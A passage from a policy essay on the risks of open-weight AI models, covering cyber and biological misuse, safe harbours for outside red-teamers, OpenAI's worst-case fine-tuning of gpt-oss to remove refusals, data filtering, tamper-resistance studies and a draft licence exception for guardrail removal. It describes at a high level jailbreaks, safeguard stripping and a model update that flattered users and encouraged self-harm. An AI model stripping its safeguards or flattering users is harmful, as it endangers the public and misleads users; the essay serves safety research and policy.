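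Hardware is another limit. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). At one byte each, they would need 700 gigabytes of memory, more than eight Nvidia H100 processors have. This rules out most people working at home, but not groups that can rent servers.

The framework's fourth step also requires comparing open models with the closed models an attacker could use instead. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an attacker can already get the same help from a jailbroken closed model, open release adds less risk than it first seems to. It still adds some, because a closed model's provider can fix the jailbreak or close the attacker's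 account.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The argument over whether openness helps defenders more than attackers became public on 24 July 2026. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urges US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter began with 25 signatories. It had more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI signed after first staying out.

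The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are hard to trace. They make two main claims about security:

- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to attacks.
- Models become safer when many outsiders can examine them, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see.

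Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied a few days later. He denied that his company wanted a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights increase access, competition and customers' control, but did not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that the results settle the question.

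Both sides have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia, and many other signatories sell cloud services or products built on open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

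These interests are a reason to check the claims, but neither text offers much evidence. The letter has no measurements of attacks prevented, and Amodei presents his view of the balance as a worry. Signing the letter did not commit a company to the view that every model should be open. Three weeks after it appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

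### Does openness help cyber defenders more?

The letter's claim about defenders has some support in cybersecurity. In Hugging Face's investigation, the defenders needed an open model. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested GLM-5.2 and found it about as good as leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Small organisations can now use abilities that only a few providers offered until recently.

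Defenders also have a basic advantage because they can repair software. If a model finds a flaw and the owner fixes it, attackers can no longer use that model to exploit the flaw. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated. He points out that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. This is the weak point in the letter's argument, because equal access to a model does not give both sides equal time or staff, and whoever acts faster benefits first.

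Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best evidence for delaying open access. The company gave the model to trusted defenders instead of releasing it generally, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That figure comes from Anthropic and covers flaws found, not flaws fixed. But the defenders had several months to work before an open model of similar ability appeared. If Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, attackers would have had the model as early as defenders did.

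That arrangement favours organisations that a provider already trusts. Hugging Face was outside OpenAI's programme for approved defenders when it needed help. Openness therefore seems most useful to defenders when attackers can already get the same abilities elsewhere, and most dangerous when a release is the first to make a new kind of attack widely available.

### Biology

The letter does not mention biological weapons, and its argument about defenders, which covers only cyberattacks, is hard to extend to them. A software company can release a fix in hours, but in Amodei's main example, a model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. If models reach that level, he is probably right that attackers would gain more than defenders from open release.

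Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They added that information might not be the main obstacle to such an attack. Both studies tested models far weaker than today's, so they are weak evidence about the risk from GLM-5.2 or its successors.

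The newer evidence is also limited. SaferAI and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more readily than US models, and SaferAI put its ability at biology tasks only a few months behind leading closed models. But producing a weapon takes much more than correct answers, including materials and practical work. None of these tests measured how much the model's answers would help someone produce one, which is difficult to measure safely.

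The letter's second claim, that many outside testers make a model safer, is also weakest for biological weapons, because nobody can withdraw a model's weights after publication if it turns out to give real help with such a weapon. Testing for this risk is therefore most useful before the weights are published.

The table applies the framework to the three harms as the evidence stood in autumn 2026.

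| | Sexual images of real people | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without open models | Photo editing and older face-swapping software | Skilled attackers with automated tools; jailbroken closed models | Published knowledge, though information may not be the main obstacle |
| Evidence of added risk | Strong: known victims and models tailored to individuals | Growing: test scores close to Mythos Preview, few documented attacks | Weak: models answer sensitive questions, but nobody has shown that this makes an attack easier |
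| Ease of defence | Hard, although platforms can remove tailored models and images | Possible where owners repair software in time | Slow; could take years |
| Main uncertainty | How much misuse moves to smaller or private sites | Whether defenders use the months before open models catch up | Whether newer models help with practical work as well as information |

### What open testing adds

Outsiders supplied most of what the public knows about the risks of GLM-5.2. Z.ai published no safety framework for the model and did not answer TechCrunch's questions. Because anyone could download the weights, evaluators could test the model without Z.ai's cooperation. Irregular, the security company that also supplied Anthropic's test environment, ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model strongest on short technical tasks.

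Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 is an even clearer example. Only someone with the weights could have measured how often the model still refused requests and how much of its ability remained after the change.

Part of the benefit of open testing only offsets a risk that the release created. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 on its own servers, nobody outside the company could have altered it, and outsiders would have had less need to measure the effect of alterations. Testing a dangerous model is therefore a poor reason to publish it. Testing is a better reason to publish models with modest abilities, because researchers can use them to study refusals without giving the public a dangerous new tool.

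Some benefits of open weights do not depend on how dangerous the model is. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated human behaviour online, including abusive speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. They also note that open weights allow scrutiny but do not guarantee it.

Weaknesses that researchers find in open models can also affect closed ones, which gives developers a warning and attackers a lead.

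Once a model is public, the risk that matters is the harm that a test or publication adds. A private test on an isolated machine adds very little. Publishing a working jailbreak for GLM-5.2 might also add little, at least for tasks that the model already performs when asked. Publishing one for GLM-5.3 would add more, because that model normally refuses plain requests.

The spread of automated tools for removing safeguards makes this judgement harder. One tool's author says he stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. For a model like that, withholding a method may delay misuse only briefly. Large models still take more computing power to alter, so withholding a method can delay their misuse for longer.

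### Policy since the NTIA's 2024 report

The US government considered the same question two years earlier. A 2023 executive order by President Biden told the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency also used marginal risk as its test and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

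That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it was explicitly provisional. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. The government has still done some of the monitoring that the NTIA recommended, most visibly through CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

The US government has been slower to decide how to respond to the results. A voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of the cyber risk of certain closed models, but it reportedly did not cover open ones when The Next Web described it. According to Axios, by late July 2026 the administration had also considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies that it suspects of copying US models by training on their outputs. Such sanctions would respond to a commercial grievance, and attackers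 would still have the weights they had already downloaded.

Amodei makes a similar objection to proposals to stop US businesses from using Chinese open models, since the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate businesses. His own proposal, mandatory testing, has a different gap, because a US law would not bind a developer in China. Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford University. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because they would endanger it too.

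## Ways to give testers access without unrestricted release

Developers can let outsiders test a model without releasing its weights to everyone. They can promise not to punish good-faith testers, give approved researchers supervised access to the weights, or widen access in stages. A developer that plans an open release can first test what an attacker could modify the model to do, or use training to reduce its dangerous knowledge. Most of these options reduce the risk of misuse by giving the developer more control over who tests the model.

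### The safe harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal for protecting outside testers. It reviews the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most of the companies' terms prohibited work that testers need to do, such as jailbreaking. Some companies promised legal protection for security research, but mainly for work on conventional problems such as unauthorised access to an account. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

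Researchers had little way to predict or challenge a penalty. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work.

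The policy review is easy to check, but the evidence on how far these policies deter research is weaker. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity. They based their account of deterrence on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who gave up on such research.

One proposal is for companies to make two separate promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue over research that follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. The company also waives any conflicting terms of use and any claim under US law on hacking or digital locks. The threat of such claims is real. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI responded in part by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

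A legal promise doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The second promise, a technical safe harbour, covers suspensions and similar restrictions. Neither protects researchers from criminal prosecution.

Someone who tests a downloaded model has no account to lose, so only the legal promise matters to them, because it would waive the licence terms. Longpre and colleagues found that much outside testing used Meta's Llama models partly because testers did not risk losing an account. If hosted providers protected testers' accounts, some researchers would no longer need to download a model, although those who study a model's internals still would.

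### Safeguards against abuse of a safe harbour

The proposal protects researchers, whoever they are, as long as they follow its rules. They must test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service. They must also keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

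Longpre and colleagues argue that this would not help malicious users, who could not justify their conduct afterwards. The argument is convincing for lawsuits, because courts judge conduct after the event anyway. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because a provider has to decide whether to block suspicious requests as they arrive, and an attacker can claim to be doing research.

Longpre and colleagues propose two solutions to this problem. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse traced to their access keys. The University of Michigan already acts as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a company could run a transparent appeals process, preferably with independent reviewers, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

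Longpre and colleagues warn that the first solution could fail if a company accepted only a few partners or left out critical ones. A university held responsible for every misuse also has a reason to turn away unaffiliated researchers. An appeals process is open to more people, but a researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

### Protections that companies and the EU have adopted

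Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found that three companies offered some protection beyond conventional security research:

- OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to "model issues research" and, in limited cases, academic research on model safety. It did so after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal.
- Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its hosted service if the tester disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise.
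- Anthropic had started paying for new jailbreaks that worked across many requests in high-risk areas, such as biological weapons.

None of these gave comprehensive protection. A bounty rewards findings the company has asked for, but does not by itself protect a researcher who publishes something unwelcome. The comparison dates from February 2025, and companies often revise their terms, so testers have to read the current ones. Klyman and colleagues want governments to require safe harbours if companies do not adopt them voluntarily. They point out that the EU already requires protections for independent research on social media platforms.

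The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to models that EU law classes as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators free access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. A company can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

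This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but each company chooses its evaluators using criteria it publishes. The code offers little to testers who are not invited. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025, so the code did not loosen Llama 4's ban on bypassing safety measures.

### Vetted access to the weights

A developer can give approved researchers access to a model's weights to study its internals, while keeping control of the file. A safe harbour for a hosted model doesn't provide this access. Researchers may connect through a monitored link or work at a secure facility, on machines with no outside connection. In principle, they can read the model's internal values, fine-tune it and remove its guardrails, with the altered copy staying with the developer.

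Government institutes already have some special access. The US and UK institutes used it to test closed models without safeguards for their Kimi K3 comparison. Other outsiders may get much less access, as in the six-day inquiry into OpenAI's agents.

The main weakness is a lack of independence. A developer that chooses the visitors, the questions and the permitted tools can steer an investigation without falsifying anything. Other scientists cannot repeat the work unless they get the same access. Having a university or public institute approve applicants would reduce the developer's conflict of interest, if the developer could not veto individual applicants.

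Cost is another barrier. A secure facility needs guarded machines and staff to supervise visitors, and the visitors have to pay for travel and take time away from other work. A small team may find it cheaper to rent a server and study an open model. Foreign researchers may also need a visa or fail a nationality check, which would leave people from a few countries to test a model used worldwide.

### Gated downloads and staged release

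With a gated download, applicants state their identity or purpose and receive the whole model file once approved. They can then do almost any research on their own machines, at little cost to the developer. The arrangement depends on every recipient keeping the file private. Meta initially offered Llama only to approved researchers in early 2023, but copies soon circulated elsewhere. Gating can slow a model's spread and give the developer a record of who received it first, but it cannot contain the file for long if many people want it.

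Staged release starts with a small group and widens access as the developer learns about the risks. Z.ai took this approach with GLM-5.3. The developer can still change the model during the early stages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* illustrates why this matters with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted GPT-4o model after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

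A developer could also use technical controls as an intermediate stage, although each has practical problems:

- Splitting the model keeps some of its layers on the developer's server. This slows the model down, because the two parts have to exchange data for every piece of text, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct a small missing part.
- Hardware locking lets a model run only on approved secure machines, which poorer research groups may not be able to afford.
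- Encryption can let people use a model without seeing its weights, but existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Leading open models have hundreds of billions.

The choice between these arrangements should depend mainly on how dangerous the model is. If it could give real help with a biological weapon, strict vetting is reasonable even though it excludes some capable researchers, because it keeps the model file contained. The same vetting would protect almost nobody if people can already download several models that are at least as capable, and it would still exclude those researchers.

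### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that plans to publish weights can first try to build the most dangerous version that an attacker could make. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests as released, even though an attacker can change the model.

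The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate for unsafe requests close to zero without damaging its general ability. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking through further training.

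OpenAI trained the biology version to search the web and gave it specialist questions for practice. It trained the hacking version on 264 competition-style security puzzles. OpenAI did not release either version and described its methods only in outline.

For comparison, the study used the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to show what people could already download, and OpenAI's closed o3 model to represent help that people might get from a hosted service. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to simulate an attacker who had jailbroken it.

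One biology test shows why a developer should test more than the released model. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Overall, the altered model was slightly better than the open models in biology. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3 only once, by one point. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web search.

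The extra training barely improved the model's hacking, which remained behind o3's. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute this largely to weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which the original training had already tried to improve.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either area, according to OpenAI's model card. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

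### What the gpt-oss study could not settle

The comparisons in the gpt-oss study have biases that work in opposite directions. One bias arose because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This made gpt-oss seem to add more to the existing risk than it probably did.

The comparison with o3 had the reverse effect. A version of o3 with no refusals is more useful to an attacker than the hosted one, whose provider can block requests and suspend accounts. An open model could therefore be weaker than the unrestricted o3 and still give an attacker more help than they could get from the hosted version.

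The researchers may also have fallen short of the worst case. Their training data was limited, their software tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most tests substituted harmless tasks for the steps of a real attack.

Even with perfect measurements, a series of small increases in risk can produce a very dangerous model if each developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

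OpenAI designed the study, ran most of it and made the final decision, so it was judging its own product. An independent body with authority to delay the release would have made the conclusion more trustworthy. Even so, the study was a much better test than counting refusals. Its conclusion applies only to gpt-oss in August 2025, and the same method could lead to a different conclusion for a model such as GLM-5.3, which is far better at hacking.

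### Filtering hazardous training data

If a model never learns a dangerous subject, removing its refusals should help an attacker less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without biology texts that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter first searched each document for words on a warning list. In the two-stage version, a small language model then examined the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

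The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the removed subject. Their resistance was more than ten times better than that of the safeguards the researchers added to finished models for comparison.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. But no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents.

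Filtering had no clear effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The results may differ because halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing it. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. It also questions whether filtering can separate attackers' skills from defenders' in fields like cybersecurity, where the two overlap.

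### Later challenges to tamper resistance

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) challenged the claim that filtered models are hard to retrain. They proved that having little or no hazardous information at release does not by itself guarantee that a model will relearn the subject slowly. In one mathematical example, a model with no such information recovered the hazardous ability in a single training step.

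They also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. After brief ordinary retraining, the filtered model answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. Under a different attack, the filtered model reached 69.3%, so it no longer appeared resistant.

Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that resistance to one attack is poor evidence of resistance to others. The experiment used three runs of 293 training steps each, far fewer than the 10,000 in the original study. On questions outside the training set, the filtered model still scored slightly lower on average, 54% against 60%, though results varied enough between runs that the gap may be due to chance. The experiment doesn't change the finding that a filtered model has less knowledge when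 it is released.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reported a more encouraging result in November. They filtered the training data and alternated ordinary training with training the model to get worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. To make a one-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The model was small, and other researchers still need to test the method against different attacks.

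Safeguards that developers add after training have a worse record. *Open Technical Problems* notes that the ones that survive repeated attacks tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* found that these safeguards are also hard to rank, because researchers use different attacks, assumptions and measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how well such protections work in real use as a key gap in the evidence.

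### Removable modules

Filtering removes knowledge that legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, may need. Training a separate model for every group of users would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a cheaper method called GRAM, which researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic developed together.

GRAM adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Text about viruses, for example, always trains the virology module but only sometimes changes the rest of the model, so the module ends up holding much of the specialist knowledge. The developer can then switch the module off for most users and leave it on for an approved laboratory. Before an open release, the developer could delete the module from the file.

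The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module had about the same effect as never training the model on that subject. The researchers needed one training run instead of five to support five combinations of knowledge. The results held in models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained the largest ones only once.

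GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels, a realistic problem with text from the internet. Filtering left the unlabelled hazardous text in the general training data, while with GRAM, much of what the model learned from that text still ended up in the right module.

Resistance to retraining is less certain. Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker about half a million tokens, compared with the 300 million O'Brien and colleagues used, and expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the missing ability. They have not tested how well the modules work after a developer trains the model to follow instructions, and they warn that closely related skills may be impossible to separate.

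Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it has not used GRAM in any of its production models and may never do so. Amodei was more hopeful in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, citing the work as a possible way to make open models safer. The method could let anyone study the refusals of the public version while only approved testers handle the version with dangerous knowledge. If somebody leaked the complete file, that version would no longer be limited to approved testers.

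### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who gets access | To what | Who decides | What research it permits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for a hosted model | Anyone who follows the rules | The hosted model | The developer, ideally with independent appeals | Jailbreaks and measurement of refusals | The developer keeps sole discretion, or attackers pose as researchers |
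| Vetted white-box access | Approved researchers | Weights on supervised machines | The developer, a university or a public institute | Inspection, fine-tuning and guardrail removal | It excludes critics and small teams, and others cannot repeat the work |
| Gated download | Approved applicants | The whole file | The developer or host | Nearly all local research | One recipient leaks the file |
| Staged release | Selected partners, then the public | Limited access, then the weights | The developer | Tests while the developer can still make repairs | Competition shortens the early stages |
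| Worst-case test before release | The developer's staff and chosen partners | Weights and advanced training tools | The developer | Expensive attempts to increase dangerous abilities | The developer judges its own product, or attackers find better methods |
| Open release after filtering or module removal | Everyone | Weights with less hazardous knowledge | The developer | Local research that does not need the missing knowledge | Users supply the knowledge or retrain the model |
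| Open release with a research exception | Everyone | The weights | The developer writes the licence, and an independent person settles disputes | Lawful guardrail research | Attackers ignore the licence |

### A draft licence exception for good-faith testing

A developer that publishes weights under a restrictive licence can protect researchers by adding an exception to the licence. Models under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence do not need one. The draft below adapts the commitments Longpre and colleagues proposed for hosted systems. It would begin, "Nothing in this licence or its policies prohibits good-faith testing that meets the following conditions."

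| Draft condition | Purpose | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester acts to find, measure, explain or fix flaws, or to investigate or defend against an attack. Paid work qualifies. | Covers companies and incident response as well as universities | An attacker claims to be doing research |
| The tester may bypass or remove guardrails and generate content that the licence forbids, as far as the test requires. | Ensures that a successful test does not itself break the licence | A tester collects far more harmful material than the test needs |
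| The tester uses only systems that they own or have permission to use, and takes reasonable steps to isolate the model. | Protects other people's computers | A developer calls any accident proof of unreasonable precautions |
| The tester obeys the law, including laws on content that is illegal to create. | Makes clear that the developer cannot waive criminal law | A developer cites a trivial or unrelated offence to withdraw protection |
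| The tester tells the developer about a flaw that could cause serious harm up to 90 days before publishing it. The developer cannot veto publication. | Gives the developer time to protect its services and next release | A developer calls every flaw serious to delay criticism, or a tester labels a serious one minor |
| The tester may publish findings, but gives altered weights or a working method for causing serious harm only to people who accept these conditions. | Lets other teams check the result without arming the public | A tester approves anyone who asks, or shares only with friends |
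| An independent person, whom both sides accept, settles disputes about good faith on the evidence of the tester's conduct. | Removes the developer's sole discretion | Either side blocks every candidate or makes the process too expensive |
| The developer will not sue, end the licence or demand compensation over testing that meets these conditions. Later changes to the licence do not affect tests already under way. | Protects long studies and published results | A tester keeps a study open for years to avoid new terms |

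The draft does not require testers to register or ask for permission. Registration would let a developer see who was investigating its model and discourage critics from starting. A tester who later has to prove good faith can rely on a dated test plan, records of how they isolated the model, and their messages to the developer.

The rule on sharing is the hardest to write. The licence needs to define "serious harm", perhaps limiting it to death, serious injury and major damage to essential services. Otherwise, developers could apply the term to embarrassing results. The rule also restricts what researchers may do with their own altered copies, so supporters of free software would still object. But it allows more than the Llama 4 terms, which forbid researchers even to make such copies.

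The exception would bind only the developer that offers it. Prosecutors and other companies could still act against a tester, and someone who released a fine-tuned version of the model under different terms might not have included the exception. A lawyer would also need to adapt the wording to the country whose law governs the licence.
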